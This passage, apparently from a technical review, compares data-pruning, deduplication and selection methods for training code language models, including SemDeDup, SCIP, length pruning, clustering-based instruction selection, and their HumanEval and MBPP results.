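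Models also did much better on problems with close matches. On MBPP, the largest StarCoderBase model, trained on The Stack, solved 72% of problems in the tenth whose solutions most closely matched its training data, and 22% in the tenth with the most distant matches. On HumanEval, it solved 75% and 31%. The gap is unlikely to be due only to problems with common solutions being easier, because two families of models trained on another collection generally did worse on the MBPP problems in StarCoderBase's training data than on the rest.

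If repeated exposure to a solution helps a model reproduce it, deleting similar files could lower benchmark scores without making the model worse at programming. Nobody appears to have tested this for SemDeDup, and there are two reasons to doubt it. The overlap is about as large for MBPP, where SemDeDup did comparatively well, and a matching function is often one of many in its file, so an embedding of the whole file may barely reflect it. The difference of seven problems could also be due to chance.

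### Later comparisons

Singh and colleagues reprinted the table in 2024 but retested only the combined rule, this time on models with 7 billion parameters. Models trained on the pruned data outperformed those trained on unpruned data on HumanEval only late in training. The experiment does not change the ranking of the other methods.

A newer study tests the opposite of the SCIP rules' assumption. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, select the files that add the most variety to those already chosen. If the rows of a matrix X are the embeddings of n chosen files, a candidate with embedding z has the leverage score

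$$\ell(z) = z^\top \left(\tfrac{1}{n} X^\top X + \lambda I\right)^{-1} z,$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a tiny constant that keeps the inverse stable. Suppose nine of ten chosen files point in the direction (1, 0) and one points in the direction (0, 1). Ignoring λ, another file at (1, 0) scores 1/0.9, or about 1.1, while another at (0, 1) scores 1/0.1 = 10. The method works through the collection in batches of 1,024 files. It repeatedly adds the files with the highest scores and then updates the matrix, so a direction loses its appeal as the selection fills up with it.

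Ma and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, of which 70% were web text and 30% code in six programming languages. They kept 40 or 50% of the available code and measured bits per byte on the reference solutions in HumanEval and in versions of MBPP for the six languages. Bits per byte is a form of prediction error, so lower is better. With half the code kept and web text filtered for quality, random selection gave 0.663, an earlier diversity method called DiSF gave 0.657, and leverage scores gave 0.637. Leverage scores did best in all four combinations of pruning level and web-text selection.

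These results are probably less noisy than the pass@1 scores in the SCIP comparison. Madaan and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for HumanEval by dividing the average score by its standard deviation across seeds. The ratio was about 7 for the share of problems solved and 124 for a measure based on how well the model predicted the reference solutions. However, a model that predicts reference solutions well may not write programs that pass the tests, and Ma and colleagues don't report how many problems their models solved.

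Files unlike those already selected get high leverage scores, and small-cluster and far-from-centroid pruning would often delete these files. The study is therefore some evidence against deleting unusual code, at least when more than half the files must be removed. It doesn't directly contradict the SCIP results, because its files came from StarCoderData, which is cleaner than raw GitHub files. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model trained partly on StarCoderData, reports that the collection was inspected manually, filtered by language-specific rules, and stripped of near-copies and malicious code. After such cleaning, an unusual file is more likely to be a rare kind of program than a broken one. Ma and colleagues did not include SemDeDup, prototype pruning, D4 or either SCIP rule among their baselines.

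## File length as a hidden factor, and simpler filters

In the SCIP comparison, every method deleted the same number of files but different amounts of text. In 2024, Singh and colleagues, all five of whom had worked on SCIP, counted the tokens and found that SemDeDup, prototype pruning and D4 had mostly deleted short files, while small-cluster pruning had deleted longer ones. The team then tested deleting the longest files, which requires no embeddings, and it did at least as well as SCIP.

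### Equal numbers of files, unequal numbers of tokens

The 12.6 million Python files contain 20.4 billion tokens, or about 1,620 per file. Each method deleted 20% of the files, or 2.52 million. The files SemDeDup deleted held 5.7% of the tokens, or 1.16 billion, so they averaged about 460 tokens each. The table repeats this calculation for the other methods.

The last column is the length of the training run in tokens divided by the number of tokens left after pruning. Yang and colleagues trained each model on 56,000 batches of 576 sequences, with 2,048 tokens per sequence. That is 66.1 billion tokens, slightly below the 67 billion they state.

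| Files deleted | Share of tokens deleted | Average length of a deleted file | Passes over the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 3.2 |
| Random | 20.0% | 1,620 tokens | 4.0 |
| Prototype pruning | 4.1% | 330 tokens | 3.4 |
| SemDeDup | 5.7% | 460 tokens | 3.4 |
| D4 | 5.8% | 470 tokens | 3.4 |
| Far from centroids | 20.2% | 1,640 tokens | 4.1 |
| Small clusters | 25.1% | 2,030 tokens | 4.3 |
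| Combined SCIP rule | 24.6% | 1,990 tokens | 4.3 |

The older methods therefore pruned much less than the file counts suggest. Random deletion makes one pass over the data 20% cheaper, and SemDeDup makes it only about 6% cheaper. At 460 tokens per file, SemDeDup would have to delete about 70% of the files to remove 20% of the tokens. (The real share would be somewhat lower, because the average would rise as the short files ran out.)

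The unequal repetition probably had little effect, since no model was trained for more than about four passes over its data. The kind of file each method deleted is more likely to matter. Small-cluster pruning and the combined rule deleted files clearly longer than average, and their models solved the most problems across the two benchmarks, though chance could explain their lead. Singh and colleagues also found in small trial runs that deleting the shortest files didn't work well. This fits the weak results of the three older methods, which deleted mostly short files.

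### How StarEncoder separates short files from long ones

The differences in length come from the embedding model. Singh and colleagues embedded the files with StarEncoder, as in the original experiment, and plotted each file's length against its distance from the nearest centroid. Most files below a certain length formed one dense cloud near the centroids, while longer files were spread over much more of the space.

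37 of the 100 centroids nearly coincide because they divide up the same cloud of short files. The team looked through these files and, apart from the Django migrations, found nothing in common among them except their length.

Two short files can therefore be close together regardless of what their code does, so SemDeDup may delete one as a duplicate, prototype pruning may delete both as typical, and D4 may do either. Some of these deletions are surely right, since many similar migrations add very little to training. But in this embedding space, a small distance between two short files is weak evidence that their contents match.

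StarEncoder's training may explain this. According to its model card on Hugging Face, StarEncoder learned to fill in hidden tokens and to predict whether two sentences are neighbours in a document. Neither task directly rewards a model for giving similar files nearby vectors.

The model card also lists a maximum input of 1,024 tokens, which is less than the average length of these files. The comparison is inexact because Singh and colleagues counted tokens with Llama's tokenizer and StarEncoder has its own. Anyone using the model has to truncate longer files or embed them in pieces, and neither paper on SCIP reports which method it used. If the files were truncated, the vector of a 500,000-token file reflects only its first 0.2%. StarEncoder could then distinguish a 300-token file from a 900-token one, but it could distinguish a 2,000-token file from a 200,000-token one only if files of those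 lengths tend to begin differently.

Singh and colleagues argue that deleting files far from centroids often means deleting long files. Their token counts only weakly support this, since far-from-centroid pruning removed almost exactly as many tokens as random deletion. The longest 20% of files hold well over 40% of the tokens, so this pruning can't have deleted mainly those. It may still have favoured moderately long files, because a few enormous ones raise the average length.

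The combined rule is also far from a pure length filter, since the files it deleted were only about a quarter longer than average. One could measure how much of SCIP's effect comes from length by deleting random files with the same lengths as the ones it deletes, but Singh and colleagues didn't include that control.

### Deleting the longest files

Training time is spent on tokens, so a file of 500,000 tokens takes up as much of it as about 300 average files. In the Python part of The Stack, the longest 2% of files hold 20% of all tokens. Singh and colleagues looked at the very longest, which have about 500,000 tokens each, and found little worth learning:

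- The longest is a list of names and phone numbers.
- The third longest is a single comment string of Chinese characters with their pronunciations.
- The fourth is a game of hangman, apparently written without loops, which repeats nearly the same if-statement thousands of times.
- The fifth is a table that maps symbols to their Unicode characters.

Length pruning deletes the longest files first until a chosen share of the tokens is gone. The team tried 10%, 20% and 50%. At 50%, the longest file left had about 3,600 tokens.

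The team fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. It drew three random samples, each half of the Python data, applied each pruning method to each sample, and trained a separate model on each result. The two baselines were no pruning and the combined SCIP rule. Each model trained for 16,000 steps of 1.3 million tokens, or about 21 billion tokens. That is about two passes over an unpruned sample, or four over a sample with 50% of its tokens pruned.

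Training on three random halves of the data gives a noise estimate, which the original comparison mostly lacked. The estimate is probably a little too low, because any two halves share about half of their files, so the three results aren't fully independent.

| Point of comparison | Deleting 50% of tokens from the longest files | Combined SCIP rule |
|---|---|---|
| After one pass over each dataset | Equal to no pruning, with half the training | Poor |
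| After 8,000 steps | 3.5 points above no pruning on HumanEval, 1.5 on MBPP | Poor |
| After 16,000 steps | No lasting lead over no pruning | Above no pruning on HumanEval, level on MBPP |

After one pass, the models trained on the shorter files had done about 4,000 steps and the models trained on everything about 8,000, so length pruning halved the number of training steps needed to reach the same scores. The 3.5-point gain at 8,000 steps equals about six HumanEval problems. It is more credible than the same gap between two single runs, but the choice of problems could still account for some of it.

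Repetition may explain why the lead at 8,000 steps had disappeared by 16,000. By then, one group of models had seen about 10 billion different tokens twice, and the other had seen about 5 billion four times. A larger source dataset should delay this effect. With the whole Python set, a developer could delete half of the tokens and still train for a total of 20 billion tokens in two passes. A run as long as the original SCIP experiment would need six and a half passes after the same pruning, and the results at 16,000 steps give little reason to expect a gain there.

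SCIP improved as training went on, and Singh and colleagues suggest it may need long runs like the original one. But even at 16,000 steps, it did no better than length pruning. A developer pruning Python files for a short fine-tuning run therefore has better evidence for sorting them by length than for embedding and clustering them.

### What short benchmarks miss

HumanEval and MBPP test models on short functions, so they can't show whether a model has become worse at long ones. Singh and colleagues therefore set aside some files before pruning and measured perplexity on them by file length. Up to about 8,000 steps, the models trained with 50% of the tokens pruned predicted short files best but were generally worse on long ones. From around 10,000 steps, their perplexity began to rise on files of every length, a sign that they were memorising their smaller dataset.

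The perplexity of models trained on unpruned data also supports the view that very long files are low in quality. Perplexity fell as files grew longer, up to the models' 4,096-token context limit, because longer files provide more context for predictions. It rose beyond that length because the team had to split the files. It fell again on the longest files, probably because they are so repetitive that losing the earlier text barely affects the predictions.

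The loss on long files may be harmless in a tool that completes single functions, but more serious in one that has to read or edit large files. Singh and colleagues point out the opposite problem in Code Llama, where training for long inputs often made the models worse at short problems.

Developers can also get long training examples without keeping long files. Singh and colleagues suggest joining the files of one repository into a single sequence, which might also teach a model how the files depend on each other. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) joined filtered repository code and longer question-and-answer examples into sequences of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

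### Length in other selection methods

Unequal lengths also complicate comparisons that don't involve embeddings. *FINDR* (Zhang and Wang) compared ways of choosing 2% of the 47 million Python files in The Stack v2 for continued training. BM25, a standard method for ranking search results, chose files by the words they shared with a small set of example tasks. DSIR chose files whose words and word pairs had similar frequencies to those in the examples. The paper's own method, also called FINDR, used words and word pairs too, but added 618 categories of Python functions and gave more weight to features that were common in the examples.

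Zhang and Wang tested the models on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems in Python. DeepSeek-Coder, a code model with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 17.5% of the problems after training on data selected by FINDR, compared with 15.9% for DSIR, 14.4% for BM25 and 15.1% without further training. Gemma, a general model with 2 billion parameters, did best with BM25 at 14.2%, just ahead of FINDR at 13.7%.

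However, BM25 selected files about five times as long. Every model made two passes over its selected files, so the BM25 models trained on far more tokens, which may explain BM25's narrow lead with Gemma. DSIR tends to select very short files. As in the SCIP comparison, the training sets had the same number of files but differed in size.

Zhang and Wang left out embedding-based methods because of the compute they require. They estimate that methods designed for selecting instructions would often need more than 10,000 GPU-hours for these Python files. That seems much too high for the kind of embedding discussed here. Embedding the 300 gigabytes of Python at the speed of D4's embedding step would take about 200 GPU-hours, so a comparison with embedding-based pruning would have been feasible.

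### Filters in recent code corpora

Recent code datasets mostly use hashing, hand-written rules and quality scores. MinHash is still the usual method for finding near-copies, and *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) traces how its settings changed. The Stack compared single tokens with a similarity threshold of 0.85. SantaCoder later switched to runs of five tokens and a threshold of 0.7, which removed another 16 to 20% of the files. StarCoder and The Stack v2 kept those settings.

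Semantic deduplication is less common. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), which describes the small model Mify-Coder, removed near-copies by semantic similarity as well as by shared runs of words. It also parsed the code and ran some of it to check that it worked.

Near-copies have become a bigger problem because some developers now train models on every past version of a file. In a random sample of 306 repositories, Chopra found that a typical history contained the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. Exact matching removed none of them because no two versions were identical, while MinHash reduced them to about two. But the MinHash software ignored dates when choosing which version to keep, and kept the current one for only 40 to 52% of files. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest beforehand raised this to 94%.

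SemDeDup would need a similar correction, since its usual rule of keeping the copy furthest from the centroid also ignores dates. Chopra notes that embedding methods could catch versions that MinHash treats as different, but that nobody had applied them to code histories. Chopra didn't train any models, so the study doesn't show how much the extra copies hurt.

After deduplication, many teams apply filtering rules that go back to StarCoder. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), the Ling-Coder-Lite paper, adopts these rules for source code and adds some of its own. Typical limits are 1,000 characters for the longest line and 100 for the average line. These limits would remove a huge table written on one line but keep a hangman game with thousands of short lines. *MidTool* (2026) also filters by the number of lines, which is closer to length pruning.

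Other teams have a language model judge the files. *Seed-Coder* (ByteDance, 2025) first removed exact copies, near-copies and files with syntax errors, which together cut the raw data by about 98%. It then had a large model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, score 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. It trained a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict those scores and used it to rate the remaining files. Deleting roughly the lowest-scoring 10% left about a trillion tokens.

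The scoring instructions assign zero to long data tables, configuration files and automatically generated code, such as code generated by Django. Singh and colleagues had found the same kinds of file, and had expected that a quality classifier might reduce the need for a separate length rule. A classifier may not fully replace such a rule, because the smaller model had difficulty identifying these zero-score files. Its average error was 0.91 points over all test files but 1.37 when every score level counted equally.

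A language model can also look for faults that an embedding barely reflects. Seed-Coder gives the example of a tidy, well-commented function that prints a message for each temperature. It prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible. The instructions ask the model to mark down such logical errors, although a score for the whole file doesn't show how many it detects.

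### Measured effects of simpler filters

Fujii and colleagues tested several filters in sequence while building SwallowCode, a dataset of Python code. They continued training Llama 3.1 8B on 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code. Only the code changed between experiments, and no model saw a code sample more than once, so repetition didn't affect the results.

The first filter deleted samples that did not compile. The second used pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style, and deleted samples that scored below 7 out of 10. This removed another 34% of the samples and raised HumanEval scores by a little more than one point. Scoring every sample with Llama 3.3 70B and deleting those below 6 improved on the pylint result by less than one point. One point on HumanEval is fewer than two problems, so none of these gains is clearly larger than chance.

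Having the same large model rewrite the code had a much bigger effect. A first round of rewriting improved names, comments and structure, and raised HumanEval scores by 7 to 9 points. A second round removed dependencies on missing code, replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial snippets into useful examples, which added 5 to 6 points. Rewriting took only 22% more computation than scoring. But the rewritten files include code written by a much stronger model, so the gain doesn't come just from cleaning the originals.

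Filtering before rewriting still helped. Models scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher when Fujii and colleagues filtered the files with the compiler and pylint before the first round of rewriting than when they rewrote the raw files.

MBPP scores, by contrast, fell by about 10 points after the first round of rewriting. Fujii and colleagues traced the drop to function names and removed MBPP from their evaluation. MBPP's tests call functions by names that often break the usual conventions, and models trained on the rewritten code tended to correct those names, so the tests couldn't find the functions. A change in training data can therefore move HumanEval and MBPP scores in opposite directions without making a model better at one kind of problem and worse at another.

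Fujii and colleagues also compared SwallowCode with Stack-Edu, an earlier dataset that used StarEncoder differently from SCIP. Stack-Edu's builders had a large model rate 500,000 code fragments for educational value, then trained classifiers based on StarEncoder to predict the ratings. They kept only the fragments with high predicted ratings, which reduced about 450 billion tokens to 125 billion, and reported better HumanEval scores than with unfiltered code. StarEncoder can therefore help judge code when it is trained on examples of good and bad files. Models trained on SwallowCode scored 17 points higher on HumanEval than models trained on Stack-Edu, a difference of about 28 problems, which is too large to be noise.

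Length also matters in the method that a team at Tencent developed for removing repeated passages, described in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. For a passage of L characters that occurs C times in the whole collection, the number of copies to keep is

$$T = \left\lceil 1 + \left(C\,(1-\tfrac{1}{N})^{C-1} - 1\right)\max\!\left(0,\,1-\tfrac{L}{512}\right) \right\rceil,$$

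where the half-brackets mean rounding up and N, which the team set to 33.3, controls how strict the rule is. A passage of 128 characters that occurs 10 times keeps six copies, and one that occurs 100 times keeps four. A passage of 512 characters or more keeps only one, however often it occurs. The team treats clearly marked blocks of code as single passages, to avoid cutting a program in half.

On web pages that contain code, this removed 10.6% of the tokens and produced the gains on four coding benchmarks given earlier. The only comparison was with no deduplication, so the result doesn't show whether varying the number of copies helps with code. On general web text, the variable rule averaged 52.9% over eight benchmarks, none of which tests programming, against 52.1% for keeping a single copy of every passage. MinHash on whole documents averaged 51.5%, compared with 51.9% without any further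 deduplication.

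## Choosing examples within clusters for code fine-tuning

Instruction fine-tuning is a short second round of training that teaches a model to respond to requests. For code, each training example is a problem with its solution, and a typical dataset has 75,000 to a few hundred thousand examples, mostly written by language models. Two datasets, OSS-Instruct and Evol-Instruct, appear repeatedly in the experiments below. OSS-Instruct has about 75,000 problems that ChatGPT wrote when given fragments of open-source code. Evol-Instruct has versions with about 80,000 and 110,000 examples, made by using a language model to make simple problems harder over several rounds.

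Code fine-tuning datasets repeat the same topics in the same style, and they include wrong solutions because checking every program is impractical. They are also small enough that deleting a whole cluster could remove a topic, so pruning methods for this data usually keep some examples from every cluster.

### From embeddings to a sample

Tsai, Liu and Ren (2024), in *Code Less, Align More*, describe a procedure with interchangeable parts.

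1. Embed each problem together with its solution, using OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Each vector has 1,536 numbers.
2. Shorten the vectors to 10 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and keeps only the position along those.
3. Cluster the short vectors with k-means, agglomerative clustering or HDBSCAN. Agglomerative clustering starts with every example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters.
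4. Score each example by how isolated or crowded its position is.
5. Draw a random sample from every cluster, with probabilities that depend on the scores.

The team tried two scores. The first is the distance from an example to its nearest neighbour in a reference set, a random tenth of the data. Isolated examples score high and are more likely to stay. The second is a kernel density estimate, which adds up the influence of all n examples at the position of example i:

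$$\rho(x_i) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x_i - x_j}{h}\right).$$

K is a bell curve, d is the number of dimensions, and h sets how far each example's influence reaches. For three examples on a line at 0, 0.1 and 1, with h = 0.1, the density is about 2.1 at the first two and 1.3 at the third, so either of the first two is easier to spare.

Oddly, the team fitted the PCA in step 2 on the HumanEval and MBPP problems and then applied it to the training data, so the 10 remaining numbers describe how the test problems differ from each other. Random selection, the main baseline, used no information from the tests. The leak doesn't seem to have helped. With k-means, the density score and half the data kept, the model scored 67.5% on HumanEval with PCA and 71.8% without it, and the MBPP score hardly changed. PCA did cut the selection time from about 22 minutes to 3.

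### How HDBSCAN deletes outliers

K-means assigns every example to a cluster, including outliers. HDBSCAN forms clusters from dense regions and leaves examples in sparse regions unclustered. Tsai and colleagues sample only from clusters, so their method removes these unclustered examples before applying any score.

HDBSCAN measures how sparse the data is around each example by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour (five is the default in scikit-learn, the library the team used). It then counts any two examples as at least as far apart as the larger of their fifth-neighbour distances. If two examples are 0.1 apart and the larger of those distances is 0.5, the algorithm counts them as 0.5 apart. This pushes isolated examples away from everything else. HDBSCAN then links examples in order of this adjusted distance and keeps the groups that have at least five members and stay together over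 a wide range of distances.

The effect is similar to SCIP's deletion of outliers from raw code, but the criterion is local. An example far from its cluster's centroid is kept if it has close neighbours.

The paper doesn't report how many examples HDBSCAN dropped, but its token counts suggest about a tenth of the data. The full dataset has 234 million training tokens, and the subsets described as 90%, 50% and 10% have 192, 106 and 21 million, or 82%, 45% and 9% of the total. Each is about nine tenths of its nominal size, as we would expect if the team sampled the subsets only from the data HDBSCAN kept.

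Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), who prune training data for code search in *MAP4CS*, object that HDBSCAN often treats rare but distinct functionality as noise. They chose a simpler clustering algorithm that assigns every example to a cluster. The same objection applies to deleting small clusters of raw files, and in both cases it is equally hard to settle without knowing what the discarded examples contain.

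### Results on DeepSeek-Coder

Tsai and colleagues combined OSS-Instruct and the larger version of Evol-Instruct into a set of 185,000 examples, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-Base, a code model with 6.7 billion parameters. They trained every model for two passes over its data. The scores below are averages of three runs with HDBSCAN and the nearest-neighbour score.

| Data kept | HumanEval | MBPP |
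|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.6% | 70.2% |
| 1% | 64.6% | 74.3% |
| 10% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 78.0% |
| 90% | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| 100% | 74.3% | 74.5% |

MBPP leaves very little room for comparing datasets, because fine-tuning on all the data raises the score by only 4.3 points and fine-tuning on 1% raises it by 4.1. On HumanEval, the full data adds 26.7 points. The 10% subset gives 85% of that gain, and the 1% subset gives 64%. A small sample therefore provides most of the benefit on both benchmarks, but the remaining data helps much more on HumanEval than on MBPP.

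The evidence that pruning improves the model is weaker. Keeping 90% of the data raised HumanEval by 2.7 points, or four to five problems. Keeping 50% raised MBPP by 3.5 points but lowered HumanEval by 3.3. These differences are within the benchmark noise discussed earlier, even for averages of three runs.

Smaller subsets also meant much shorter training. With 512 examples per update, the full dataset allows about 720 updates and the 10% subset about 70. Below 10%, the team reduced the batch to 32 examples, so 1,850 examples (1% of the total) allow about 115 updates. The larger number of updates may be why the 1% subset did better than the 10% subset on MBPP. However, the paper puts the 1% subset at about 700 examples, which would allow only about 45 updates. The subset's token count fits 1,850 examples better.

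### Does the clustering algorithm matter more than the score?

Tsai and colleagues conclude from two comparisons on MBPP that the choice of clustering algorithm is critical and the score less important. In the first, they sampled from clusters without any score. All three clustering algorithms generally did better than random selection from the whole dataset, especially when little data remained, and HDBSCAN was most consistently the best. In the second, they kept HDBSCAN and changed the score. The nearest-neighbour score did slightly better than the others, but only over part of the range of pruning levels.

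HDBSCAN produces clusters of a different shape from those of the other two algorithms, and it is the only one that discards outliers. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. One could test the effect of discarding outliers by deleting the same outliers and then sampling at random from the remaining data.

K-means by itself may add little, because a random half of every large cluster has almost the same composition as a random half of the whole dataset. *Data-efficient LLM Fine-tuning for Code Generation* (Lv, Xia and Huang, 2025) compared k-means selection, using 10 clusters, with random selection. DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on 40% of OSS-Instruct, scored 62.2% on HumanEval with both methods, and 72.9% on MBPP with k-means against 75.7% with random selection. CodeLlama, fine-tuned on 30% of Evol-Instruct, scored 1.8 points higher on HumanEval with k-means than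 with random selection, and 0.3 points lower on MBPP.

Another result from Tsai and colleagues doesn't fit their conclusion well. In a test of what to embed, k-means with half the data kept reached 73.1% on HumanEval when the embedding covered both problem and solution, and about 69% when it covered only one. The PCA test also used k-means and half the data, but reached only 67.5%. Something other than the clustering algorithm, such as the score or chance, must explain this 5.6-point difference. It is larger than the 2.1-point difference between k-means (73.1%) and HDBSCAN (71.0%).

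### Clustering by effect on the model

Two problems that look different can have the same effect on a model during training. CluSTER, the method in *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning*, therefore represents each example by an estimate of how it would change the model, instead of by its text embedding.

The team runs the model over an example and, at each token, takes the last layer's vector h and the probability p that the model gave to the correct token. It averages (p − 1)h over all tokens and normalises the result. At each token, (p − 1)h is the gradient for the output weights of the correct token, so tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty contribute almost nothing.

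K-means then makes one cluster per GPU, and the method shrinks every cluster to the size of the smallest. On OSS-Instruct with four GPUs, the clusters had 18,216, 21,283, 14,901 and 20,797 examples, so cutting each to 14,901 kept 79% of the data. Each GPU trains on one cluster. To restore each cluster's original influence, the method multiplies that GPU's gradients by the cluster's original size divided by the average original size. The largest cluster gets a weight of 1.13 and the smallest 0.79.

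Within each cluster, CluSTER keeps the examples furthest from the centroid. Prototype pruning follows the same rule, whereas HDBSCAN pruning deletes outliers. Models trained on 68% of Evol-Instruct scored 50.2% on HumanEval with the furthest examples, 47.2% with random ones and 45.7% with the most central. On MBPP, the three scores were within 0.6 points of each other, and when the training data came from OSS-Instruct, the differences were mostly below one point. Unusual examples thus seem at least as useful as typical ones here, but CluSTER measures distances between gradients, so the result doesn't carry over directly to text embeddings.

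The main results on Evol-Instruct are for CodeLlama-Python-7B, averaged over three runs.

| Data kept | CluSTER, HumanEval | CluSTER, MBPP | Random, HumanEval | Random, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | – | 48.6% | 64.5% |
| 68% | 50.2% | 62.5% | 46.7% | 45.7% |
| 51% | 48.8% | 62.6% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 35% | 47.0% | 61.2% | 45.6% | 43.7% |

With 68% of the data, CluSTER roughly matches full training, scoring slightly higher on one benchmark and slightly lower on the other. Its 16.8-point lead over random selection on MBPP depends on a baseline with very strange results.

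### Why random selection fell to 45.7%

Lost information can't explain the drop on MBPP. Removing the first third of the examples at random lowered the MBPP score by 18.8 points, while removing about half of the remainder lowered it by only another 2.0. The first removal lowered the HumanEval score by only 1.9 points. According to Lv and colleagues, the same model scores 58.1% on MBPP without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on a random 68% of the examples made it 12 points worse.

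Lv and colleagues also fine-tuned this model on a random 30% of the same dataset. It scored 60.2% on MBPP, almost the same as the 60.7% it scored with all the data. They made three passes over the data instead of two and used a different batch size, but those differences shouldn't account for a 15-point gap.

A single unlucky run doesn't explain the fall either, since the three runs at 68% varied by only about two points and the fall recurs at every size. On OSS-Instruct, CluSTER's own random baseline hardly fell, from 66.1% with all the data to 65.9% with 79% of it.

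The team's other experiments rule out the choice of examples as the main cause. When CluSTER picked examples at random within its equal-sized clusters, the model scored 62.7% on MBPP. After weighting, that sample has nearly the same balance of topics as a plain random one. That leaves the way the models were trained or tested. Removing the weights lowered MBPP to 56.1% at 68% but only to 61.8% at 51%, which suggests that MBPP scores were unstable in this setup.

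One possible explanation is the kind of mismatch in function names that lowered Fujii and colleagues' MBPP score by about 10 points. *Efficient Code LLM Training via Distribution-Consistent and Diversity-Aware Data Selection* also reports a large drop on MBPP alone. Fine-tuning on the hardest examples lowered DeepSeek-Coder's MBPP score to 62.4%, from 72.0% without fine-tuning, while its HumanEval score was within about a point of the one from random selection. An error in training or evaluating the random baseline is equally possible. Checking the generated programs would probably settle the question, since wrong names are easy to tell from wrong logic.

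The results on OSS-Instruct are a better guide to what CluSTER adds. Averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions, it scored 56.8% with 79% of the data, against 56.2% for random selection. With 40% of the data, it scored 55.9% against 54.7%. Training on all the data gave 57.6%. The time saving is also modest when pruning is mild, because selection takes time. Selection and training together took 1.11 hours with 79% of the data and 0.88 hours with 59%, compared with 1.13 hours for training on everything.

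### Tests on other models and datasets

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CODEBLOCK*, used the method of Tsai and colleagues as a baseline. They drew on 300,000 examples from a newer dataset, OpenCodeInstruct, and fine-tuned five models for one pass. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, including HumanEval, MBPP and two harder sets from BigCodeBench.

| Model | All data | Random | Method of Tsai and colleagues |
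|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 52.7% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 60.0% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.4% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Seed-Coder 8B | 65.1% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 54.5% | 55.7% | 57.0% |

The clustering method beat random selection on three models and lost on two, with an average lead of only 0.1 points, even though it used 13.2% of the answer tokens and random selection used 6.9%. This is the most useful test of the method so far, because another group ran it on several models, and it gives little reason to prefer clustering to a random sample. Random selection also beat the full dataset on four of the five models, so there was hardly any loss that a better selection method could have prevented.

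Other methods have beaten random selection by adding a second criterion to clustering or by spreading the sample more deliberately. Lv and colleagues took the hardest examples from each k-means cluster. They measured difficulty as the perplexity of the solution given the problem, divided by the perplexity of the solution alone, so a high value means that reading the problem helps the model little. With 40% of OSS-Instruct selected this way, DeepSeek-Coder scored 68.3% on HumanEval, compared with 62.2% for random selection, a gain of ten problems. Its MBPP score rose by only 0.2 points. Selecting by difficulty without clustering gave 62.8% on HumanEval, so the combination seems to matter, although each figure is a single score.

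The method in *Efficient Code LLM Training via Distribution-Consistent and Diversity-Aware Data Selection* selects examples without clustering them. It places one movable point in the embedding space for each example to be selected, then adjusts the points so that each is drawn towards nearby examples and pushed away from the other points. It keeps the example closest to each point. Fine-tuned on 10,000 of 92,000 Python examples chosen this way, DeepSeek-Coder scored 69.5% on HumanEval and 77.2% on MBPP, compared with 64.6% and 74.3% for random selection and 67.1% and 74.9% for all the data. K-Center, which maximises variety alone, was no better than random selection on HumanEval.

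Selection may help more when the data are worse. *QAQ* (Lei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used about 310,000 synthetic examples, some with invented terminology or answers unrelated to the question. Training DeepSeek-Coder on a random quarter of them lowered its score by 4.3 points on HumanEval and 3.2 on MBPP compared with the full set. Selecting examples with RDS+, an embedding method, lowered it by only 1.2 points on HumanEval and not at all on MBPP. But RDS+ picks the examples closest to a few seed problems, here 25 from HumanEval and 25 from MBPP. Its result therefore shows how well selection can prepare a model for a known test, rather than how well it can prune a dataset for general use.

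### SemDeDup and D4 on instruction data

None of these comparisons includes SemDeDup or D4, and no published test on code instructions seems to fill the gap. Developers do use close relatives of SemDeDup on this kind of data. *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* (2024) builds its dataset one example at a time and decides whether to add each candidate from its embedding distance to the nearest example already chosen. (The printed formula accepts candidates below the distance threshold, which would favour duplicates and is presumably a slip.)

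*Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) describes a more cautious version. The team embedded only the instructions, flagged pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.90, and then used a language model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, to judge whether the two problems were functionally identical. The second check matters because two sorting problems can have nearly the same wording but different constraints, and SemDeDup's threshold alone would delete one of them.

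## Embedding model, cluster count, threshold and model size

The comparison of pruning methods on Python files used a single embedding model and cluster count, so we can't tell whether other settings would have changed the ranking. Researchers have varied these settings on photographs, web text and small language tasks, but none of the tests described below measured coding ability.

Abbas and colleagues used SemDeDup to cut LAION-440M, their collection of captioned images, to 40% of its size. They changed one setting at a time and trained a CLIP model on each pruned version.

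| Setting | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Standard: own CLIP embeddings, 50,000 clusters, keep the copy furthest from the centroid | 66.90% |
| Embeddings from OpenAI's CLIP | 66.96% |
| 10,000 clusters | 66.56% |
| 70,000 clusters | 67.11% |
| Keep a random copy | 66.90% |
| Keep the copy nearest the centroid | 66.73% |

None of these changes moved accuracy by more than 0.34 points.

### Exchanging the embedding model

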